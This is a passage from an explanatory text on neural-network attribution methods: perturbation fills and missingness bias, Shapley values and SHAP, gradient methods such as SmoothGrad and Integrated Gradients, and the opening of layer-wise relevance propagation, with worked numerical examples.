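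Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves coarse shapes and colours. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, a good classifier can often use these and the surroundings to fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region.

Generative infilling, the synthesised background that some versions of LIME use, approximates the conditional version. Chang and colleagues use such fills when searching for the mask. On 1,971 photographs, less of the resulting map fell outside the box drawn around the object than when the fill was mean colour, blur or noise. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because a classifier may really use the background.

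The quality of the infilling network also matters. *Inpainting Insights* measured how far the filled pictures were from real ones (lower is better). An older infilling network scored 56.5, worse than plain patches of the mean colour at 30.5, while a newer network, LaMa, scored 6.7. However, when a few pixels of the rose hips were left at the edge of a mask, LaMa painted the hidden rose hips back in. Widening the mask by a few pixels stopped this. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to turn the masked part into the classifier's second choice. It limits the mask to half of the picture because with larger masks the generator often just adds another object.

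For text, the usual placeholder for a removed word, called a mask token, may not be neutral if the model wasn't trained with it. Deleting the word instead shifts the positions of all the words after it. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process each as a token, so one can remove a patch by dropping its token, without putting anything in its place. This doesn't work for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture and need a value for every pixel.

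### Why a strange input changes the answer

Training shapes a network's output only on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, the fill can act as evidence, so the score may change even if the covered part carried no information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph. The black squares made the image look like a crossword, and ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the removed patches were the most important, the least important or chosen at random.

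Across many photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the image by the time a quarter of it was blacked out. Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours, and the top features agreed between colours barely more than random explanations would. By contrast, a vision transformer with dropped tokens mostly kept its original prediction or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast in further examples.

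The bias can also make a model miss a disease. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant areas were masked, even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution computed from such outputs would count those areas as evidence of a tumour. Built-in handling of missing values does not always reduce the bias. On two medical datasets, the missing-value option in XGBoost, a decision-tree program, made it worse.

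Their own correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs match the network's predictions on the complete ones. This reduced the bias on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the network on masked inputs did. However, the explanation then describes the network together with its correction, so anyone studying the original network has to distinguish the two.

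No fill avoids the problem entirely. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that a good baseline should remove information while keeping the input in-distribution, but finds that the fills which remove information most efficiently push inputs off-distribution faster.

### Is the effect still a fact about the network?

One reply is that off-distribution inputs still show how the network behaves. If black squares change its answer from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", that is a fact about the network, and Fong and Vedaldi grant that artefacts are informative for this reason. But the drop in the "flatworm" score doesn't measure how much evidence for "flatworm" the squares covered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) favours in-distribution inputs for the related reason that an explanation should convey what its readers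 take it to convey.

But filling in removed inputs with realistic values can hide which inputs the network uses. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data and the network returns x1. At (2, 2), setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2, which correctly shows that the network uses x1, even though (0, 2) never occurs in the data. A perfect infilling model would use x2 to restore x1 to 2, so the output would not change and x1 would get no credit.

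The intervention shows which inputs the function depends on, and the conditional version shows what information the answer would lose. An auditor checking whether a network uses a forbidden variable needs the intervention, because a realistic fill could reconstruct that variable from the others. A plain fill is riskier for a heatmap meant to show where the evidence in a photograph lies, so it makes sense to repeat the explanation with several fills. Fong and Vedaldi took a similar approach. They learned masks using blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 photographs using blur, noise and a constant colour. The scores fell quickly with all three.

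## How do Shapley values divide a decision among the inputs?

Leave-one-out counts an effect twice when two features produce it together. The Shapley value avoids this by adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes. That change depends on which features were added earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that has to pay each employee a fair share of its daily profit, which depends on which employees come to work.

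### Averaging over orders

The small network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, has only two orders:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In each order, the steps go from the baseline output to the full output, so they add up to 2, and so do their averages. The same holds for any network, so Shapley values are always complete. They also give credit to both inputs in the redundant network from the previous section, which outputs 1 if either input is present. Whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 on average, whereas leave-one-out gave both zero.

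For d features, let v(S) be the network's score when only the features in the set S are present. This v is the value function. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) - v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the features of S come before i, since those features have |S|! possible orders and the ones after i have (d - |S| - 1)!.

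LIME with equal weights also gave 1.5 and 0.5, but the two methods can differ when there are more than two features. Suppose an output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value is 1/3. LIME with equal weights gives each feature only 1/4, because the other two are both present in one case out of four, so the three values add up to 3/4 instead of the full output of 1.

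### The axioms behind the formula

Many other rules produce complete attributions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the three further conditions that single out Shapley's:

- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal credit.
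- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two.

These conditions determine the small network's Shapley values without any averaging. The network outputs 1 whenever x1 is present, plus another 1 when both inputs are present. In the first part, x2 is a dummy, so x1 gets the full 1. In the second part, the inputs are symmetric, so each gets 0.5. By additivity, x1 gets 1.5 in total and x2 gets 0.5.

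Additivity is the hardest of the three to justify. Kumar and colleagues show that the other two also allow a rule that gives dummies nothing and splits the total evenly among the remaining features. On the small network, that rule gives (1, 1). They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula without additivity. It introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. In place of additivity it requires consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, the feature's attribution must not fall. The even split fails this test. Suppose a network outputs 1 with x1 alone, 4 with x2 alone and 6 with both. Here x1 adds 1 when first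 and 2 when second, as it does in the small network, but the even split gives it 3 here and 1 in the small network. Consistency is easier to defend than additivity because it is a property most people would want explanations to have.

### Computing the values

The formula requires the score for every set of features, which means 2^d evaluations for d features. Sampling orders at random instead takes about d evaluations per order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores passages of text supplied to a language model, uses 50 orders for about 10 passages. That takes roughly 500 evaluations instead of 1,024. For 100 passages, the same 50 orders would take 5,000 evaluations instead of about 1.3 × 10^30.

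Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, gets Shapley values from LIME's weighted regression by changing the weights. A mask that keeps k of the d features has the weight

π(k) = (d - 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d - k))

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the network on both. For the small network this means b = 0 and w1 + w2 = 2. The other two masks have equal weights, so the regression minimises (1 - w1)² + (0 - w2)², and the solution is again 1.5 and 0.5.

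With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a mask that keeps one or nine features 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about pictures, explains that a single feature's effect is most visible in very small and very large sets of features. Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP therefore relies heavily on inputs with most features removed, although these are usually the least like the training data. With more than a few dozen features, it has to sample masks, so its values become estimates. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer model evaluations than sampling each feature's contributions separately.

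Shapley values can be calculated exactly and quickly for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests that lead to a leaf, which holds the output. The small network's masked outputs fit a tree that first tests whether x1 is present. If x1 is absent, the output is 0. Otherwise, the tree tests for x2, and the output is 2 if x2 is present and 1 if it is absent.

By additivity, one can compute Shapley values leaf by leaf and add them up. Consider a leaf with output c that requires r particular features to be present and m others to be absent. A required feature switches this leaf on only if it arrives after the other required features and before all the forbidden ones, so it receives

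c · (r - 1)! m! / (r + m)!

and each forbidden feature loses c · r! (m - 1)! / (r + m)!. The leaf "x1 without x2" has c = 1, so it gives 0.5 to x1 and takes 0.5 from x2. The leaf "both present" has c = 2 and gives 1 to each. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5. The work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of sets, and the values for a collection of trees are the sums over its trees. TreeSHAP, from 2018, made such calculations standard for tree models. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the leaf-by-leaf method to combinations of features. A neural network has no leaves to count, so this shortcut reaches it only through a tree fitted to its outputs.

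### Choosing the value function

The discussion so far takes v(S) as given, but v(S) depends on what replaces the absent features. With a fixed baseline, even the way the data is coded can change a feature's contribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues give two equivalent models that differ only in how they code gender. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender contributes 0 if men are coded as 0, and -10 if they are coded as 1.

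Averaging over many replacement values is more common. The interventional version draws these values without regard to the present features, while the conditional version draws them from inputs that share the present features' values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but Kernel SHAP fills in absent features as if they were independent of the rest, so it computes the interventional version, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

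Two small networks show what can go wrong. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, each has a mean of zero, and the input is (2, 2). In the interventional column, zero replaces an absent feature.

| Network | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| x1 + 10 · max(0, x2 - x1) | (-8, 10) | (1, 1) |

The first network doesn't use x2, but the conditional version gives x2 half the credit because knowing x2 is as good as knowing x1. The second network gives the same outputs as the first on all real data, where x2 - x1 is always zero. But the interventional version gives the second network very different attributions, because it evaluates the network at inputs that never occur, such as (0, 2), where the output is 20.

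Kumar and colleagues cite some researchers who find it paradoxical to credit an input that cannot change the output, and others who want such inputs credited. If a lender's model uses postcodes that stand in for race, the conditional version can reveal the link even though the model never reads race. But this version requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another for every possible set, and those estimates come from outside the network.

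The interventional version is easier to compute and reflects the function itself more closely, but it is easy to manipulate because it relies on artificial inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which a model discriminated on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Kumar and colleagues argue that a fair division of winnings is often the wrong model for an explanation, whichever value function one uses. For example, the function x1 times x2 outputs 1 at (10, 0.1). If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though raising x2 by 0.1 would add 1 to the output and raising x1 by 0.1 would add only 0.01.

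In another of their examples, a person scores 2 - (x - 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, against an average of 0, so x has a Shapley value of 2. Any change to x would lower that person's score, though they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would help. There are also general proofs that SHAP can be uninformative about such changes.

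The even split of the product is arguably reasonable, because neither input produces anything without the other. Shapley values divide the difference between this output and a reference output. Slopes are better for showing how the output would respond to a further change. This limits the practical use of Shapley values, since many people who ask for an explanation want to know what to change.

A harder problem is that the shares depend on which features are listed. Suppose a network multiplies two independent inputs, A and B, which each average zero but equal 1 in the decision being explained. Each gets a share of 1/2. Now add a third input, C, that always equals B. Under the conditional version, A's share rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. Two auditors with different lists of features would therefore report different results for the same network behaviour. One proposed remedy counts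 only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy of B gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues object that the shares then depend on how much the user knows about the causes.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from logic instead. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever the other features are. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. Two inputs are enough to produce this if the output can be any number:

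| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | -2 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x1 = 1 guarantees that output whatever x2 is. The average output over all four equally likely inputs is 0.5, so the attributions must add up to the remaining 0.5. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, but learning it after x2 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. These two effects average to zero, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets the full 0.5.

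*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the averaging and argues that some sets of features should not count. A defender of Shapley values can answer that both numbers are correct as averages, because learning that x2 = 1 does raise the expected output while x1 is unknown. The objection still holds if someone reads the values as a ranking of what settled the answer, and a reader who wants a guarantee needs a rule instead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but leaves their frequency to future research.

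### Combinations of words in long texts

A single number per feature also hides the difference between cooperation and redundancy. For two features, the interaction is

v(both) - v(x1 only) - v(x2 only) + v(neither)

For the small network this is 2 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 1, so together the inputs add something that neither adds alone. For the redundant network it is 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds the important groups of features without testing every group. It writes the network's output under each masking as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. A term's sign flips when an odd number of its group's features are masked. The small network has a constant term of 0.75 and terms of 0.75 for x1, 0.25 for x2 and 0.25 for the pair. Doubling the two single-feature terms gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5. With more features, the conversion also uses terms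 for larger groups.

In language models, most of these terms are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks so that the terms fall into a limited number of sums, many of which contain only one large term. Further masks flip that term's sign in a pattern that reveals which features belong to it. The patterns come from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The method works for inputs of about 1,000 features, but takes about 20,000 queries for 100.

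In the sentiment and captioning examples they checked, Butler and colleagues found that when a group of words mattered, so did more than 80% of the smaller groups formed by dropping one word. ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because its boosted decision trees learn this pattern easily. The trees did poorly in simulations where the pattern was absent.

Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP predicted a language model's outputs on masked texts worse than always guessing the average. The test put SHAP at a disadvantage because the masks hid about half the words at random, and Kernel SHAP gives such masks the least weight. Shapley values are also designed to divide one output fairly among the inputs, which doesn't require predicting the outputs on other texts.

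Measuring the joint effects of words can reveal patterns that scores for individual words miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

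ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, improves on ProxySPEX by reading interactions from the fitted trees leaf by leaf, which is much faster. It can also estimate the part of the network's behaviour that the trees missed and add it back. Across 54 datasets it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Some of the explained models were themselves made of trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also did better on image, language and graph networks. The correction for what the trees missed helps mainly with fewer than 30 features, and can make the estimates worse when there are many features or large groups.

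It is less certain whether people can use such output. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX recovered the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts that SPEX improves faithfulness but questions this comparison, because the annotators marked a plain list of text, while SPEX returns logical combinations.

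### Testing SHAP inside a language model

Features can be words, but they can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal values as a mixture of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because these features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect the model (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*).

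Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions. For the causal test, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between attributions and measured effects, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

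| Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | -0.05 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | -0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the two SHAP correlations for size and the probe weights' correlation for direction remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Averaged over 2,000 sentences, SHAP values thus weakly predicted which features matter but did not predict the direction of their effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP for each sentence separately, it predicted direction slightly better than chance, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

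Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they would know what caused a change in GPT-2's preference. When they added a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

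SHAP's calculation is exact for a linear probe, so the low correlations there cannot come from SHAP misdescribing the probe. The most plausible cause is that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. A classifier can detect sentiment from features that play little part in GPT-2's choice of the next word. Anyone who explains a probe to learn about the model behind it therefore has to test the model directly. Agreement between explanation methods is not a substitute for that test. On the neural probe, SHAP's rankings correlated at 0.42 and 0.62 with those of two gradient methods, but all three matched the measured effects poorly.

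## What do gradients show, and why are they averaged?

Methods that remove features need a new query for every mask. A gradient gives the score's slope for every feature in one backward pass through the network. Even for a photograph with 50,000 pixels, this takes about as much work as a few queries. A saliency map shows these slopes as a heatmap, highlighting the pixels where a slight change would alter the score most.

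### Sensitivity and contribution

A slope measures how sensitive the output is to an input, rather than how much that input contributed to the output. At (2, 1), the small network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) has the gradient (1, 1), so the same slight change to either input has the same effect. The gradient doesn't reflect that x1 is twice as far from the baseline of zero as x2. Gradient times input accounts for this distance by multiplying each slope by the input's value, which gives (2, 1). However, these products add up to 3, while the network's output is 2.

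The surplus arises because gradient times input extends the slope at (2, 1) back to the baseline. If the slope never changed, the output at (0, 0) would be -1, a drop of 3. The network's actual output levels off at zero once x1 + x2 falls below 1, so it drops by only 2.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the slopes by the input gives any pixel with the value zero an attribution of zero, whatever its slope. If zero stands for black, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background cannot highlight the ball. The multiplication can also make a sharp edge in the photograph appear in the heatmap when the slopes have no edge there.

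The signs of the slopes are also hard to interpret. Brightening a ball's pixels may raise the "ball" score when the ball is white on a dark background, and lower it when the ball is dark on a bright one. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for ordinary photographs by ignoring the signs, but those maps no longer separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

### Flat regions and erratic slopes

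A feature can matter a lot and still have a slope of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 - max(0, 1 - x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The redundant network from the earlier sections, 1 - max(0, 1 - x1 - x2), also saturates at (1, 1), where both slopes are zero.

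Shattered gradients cause a different problem, because the slopes are large but erratic. Balduzzi and colleagues studied them in untrained networks, but Smilkov and colleagues also saw strong fluctuations in a trained image classifier. They moved in small steps between two photographs that looked identical and recorded the slopes for a single pixel. The slopes changed sharply along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. A saliency map can therefore depend on details of the photograph that are too small to see.

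### SmoothGrad: averaging over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k)

Here ∂f/∂x_i is the slope for feature i, and each of the n noise samples ε_k comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose σ = 1 for the small network at (2, 1). Both slopes are 1 when the noisy inputs add up to more than 1, which happens 92% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so SmoothGrad gives about (0.92, 0.92). These averages still measure sensitivity. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (1.84, 0.92), which adds up to 2.76, so the result is not complete either.

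Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They compared maps for 200 random photographs by eye and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of plain gradients, but judging by eye tests a map's plausibility more than its faithfulness to the network.

The average of the slopes is also the slope of the average output, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds the same noise to its inputs give identical explanations on average. Someone who can only query a network can therefore estimate SmoothGrad by fitting a linear model to the outputs.

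The noise level works much like LIME's kernel width. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Low noise may also keep the samples within a flat region. For the redundant network at (1, 1), noise of 0.1 leaves both attributions at almost zero, while noise of 1 raises them to 0.24. SmoothGrad therefore helps mainly with erratic slopes, and with saturation only when the noise is large.

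### Integrated Gradients: averaging along a path

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

φ_i = (x_i - x'_i) ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα, for α from 0 to 1

For the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The sum inside the ReLU is 3α - 1, which is negative for the first third of the line. Both slopes are 0 there and 1 for the remaining two thirds, so each averages 2/3. The attributions are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, which add up to 2. In the redundant network, the slopes are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so each input gets 1/2.

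Adding up slopes multiplied by small steps gives the total change in a function, so Integrated Gradients is always complete. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

φ_i ≈ (x_i - x'_i) · (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + (k/m)(x - x')), for k = 1 to m

With 10 points, 7 of the slopes in the small network are 1, which gives (1.4, 0.7) and a total of 2.1. With 100 points the total is 2.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off.

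Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given target. Several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer needed, they found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

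### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues saw no reliable way to test attributions by experiment, because a bad result might come from the network, the altered inputs or the attribution method. They started instead from properties that any good method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
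- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

The other properties are completeness and the three conditions behind the Shapley value: dummy, symmetry and additivity. Additivity is called linearity here because it also covers weighted sums. Symmetry here applies only to features whose values equal each other in the input and also in the baseline.

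Plain gradients fail the sensitivity condition because of saturation. They do satisfy implementation invariance, since a slope depends only on the function. For example, these two networks have the same output for every input, although they subtract the 1 at different stages:

max(0, max(0, x1) - 1 - max(0, x2))

max(0, max(0, x1 - 1) - max(0, x2))

Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, -0.5) for both networks at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero. Rules that alter the gradient layer by layer, which the next section covers, can give the two networks different attributions.

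Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with all these properties. They reasoned that four of the axioms (implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness) force a method to add up slopes along some path, and that symmetry then forces the path to be straight. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to both steps. An average over several paths also satisfies the four axioms, and a path can satisfy symmetry while being straight only in the cases that axiom covers.

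Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the second step by requiring that a change of units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change a feature's attribution. Among methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this condition and symmetry. They give three other sets of axioms that lead to the same formula, but doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

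### Other paths and other baselines

The choice of path changes the attributions even for the small network. The straight line gives (1.33, 0.67), while the Shapley value gives (1.5, 0.5) because it averages the attributions over the paths that move one input at a time from its baseline value to its real value.

The two methods can differ much more than this. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because neither produces anything while the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their argument about computation is firmer. For the Shapley value, adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image in a single order takes 10,000 queries.

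The baseline matters at least as much. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. Several baselines can meet the first condition and still give different attributions. The small network outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but these baselines give the attributions (4/3, 2/3), (1, 1) and (2, 0), respectively. A drawback of a black image is that black pixels in the photograph match the baseline, so they get zero attribution, like the black ball.

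*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs. One quality score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 when a blurred copy of the photograph replaced an all-zero image as the baseline. The choice of baseline also matters inside a network. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the two main steps in each layer of BERT, an older language model, and compared the combined result with attributions for the whole layer. Agreement between the two depended mainly on the baseline for the first step, attention, which mixes information between words.

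One response, called expected gradients, is to average over many baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging over the three baselines above gives about (1.44, 0.56). *FRInGe* (2026) cites particle physics work in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than using a baseline of zero. The average still depends on which examples go into it.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that even when the baseline and the input are both physically possible, the straight line between them can pass through impossible states, where the slopes may be unrealistic. Erratic slopes can also survive the averaging. According to *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), a single path can accumulate noise and produce speckled maps. Samek and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of averaging by applying Integrated Gradients along several randomly drawn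 paths.

### Does smoothing remove noise or information?

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle in gradient maps is meaningless or accurately reflects how the network decides. Later work has addressed this by splitting the network's function into slow trends and fast ripples. A ripple only 0.01 high that repeats a hundred times per unit has slopes of up to 6, enough to hide a steady slope of 1. Averaging with noise of 0.01 removes the ripple almost completely.

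Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that, in general, gradients amplify fast ripples and added noise suppresses them. The noise level therefore determines which part of the network's behaviour dominates the map. They also prove that a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory explanations at different noise levels. Users may be tempted to pick the level whose map matches their expectations.

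Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured what smoothing costs. Their measure of graininess is the expected frequency of the heatmap e:

EF(e) = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

S(ω) is the share of the map's variation that occurs at spatial frequency ω, so a map speckled pixel by pixel scores high and one with broad patches scores low. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the gradient of the smoothed function that a method in effect explains, added up over the data. Since that smoothed function is usually unavailable, they estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency:

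ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) - EF(e)|

They trained one image classifier with ReLU units and another with softplus units, ln(1 + exp(βa))/β, which replace ReLU's sharp bend with a gradual curve. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
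| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduced graininess by about a quarter but left a large gap, while Integrated Gradients left the maps as grainy as before. The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, so changing the units reduced graininess more than either method. Mehrpanah and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that, for images, grainy gradients reflect sharp changes in the network's function. If so, much of the graininess is information about the network that SmoothGrad hides.

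Only those who train the network can replace ReLU with softplus, and the resulting explanations describe the new network, not the original. SmoothGrad's gap also varied with architecture, and was 0.017 on ResNet-50 but only 0.001 on a vision transformer.

The estimated gap is a limited measure of faithfulness. It compares only how grainy two maps are, so maps that highlight different objects could have a gap of zero. It also treats the plain gradient as perfectly faithful by definition. In the redundant network at (1, 1), the plain gradient has a gap of zero even though it assigns zero to both inputs and accounts for none of the output.

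## How do propagation rules trace a decision back through the layers?

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients account for the network's nonlinearity by averaging gradients over many inputs. Propagation methods instead use a single input and change the backward pass. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

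LRP first runs the network forward and stores the output of every neuron. It then takes the score for one answer as the relevance of the output neuron and divides that relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Each of those neurons may receive relevance from several neurons above, so LRP adds these amounts before dividing the total among the neurons below. The process ends when all the relevance has reached the input features.

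Suppose neuron j has output a_j and feeds neuron k through the weight w_jk. Its contribution to k is z_jk = a_j w_jk. Adding up all the contributions and the bias of k gives z_k, the sum inside the neuron. The simplest propagation rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) R_k

In the network max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (2, 1), the contributions are 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and -1 from the bias. They add up to 2, which is also the relevance to divide, so LRP-0 gives each term a relevance equal to its contribution.

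### Conservation

LRP aims for conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. Samek and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. In the small network, the total is right only if it includes the bias, since 2 + 1 - 1 = 2. The attributions of the two inputs alone add up to 3, so they are not complete.

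Bach and colleagues suggest sharing the bias's part among the inputs if necessary. An equal split gives (1.5, 0.5), which happens to match the Shapley values at this input. At (3, 0.5) the same procedure gives (2.5, 0), while the Shapley values are (2.25, 0.25).

Conservation alone does not make a rule sensible. Bach and colleagues describe a rule for linear classifiers that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. It conserves relevance, but it gives every feature the same sign as the score, so no feature can count against the answer. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

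### The main rules

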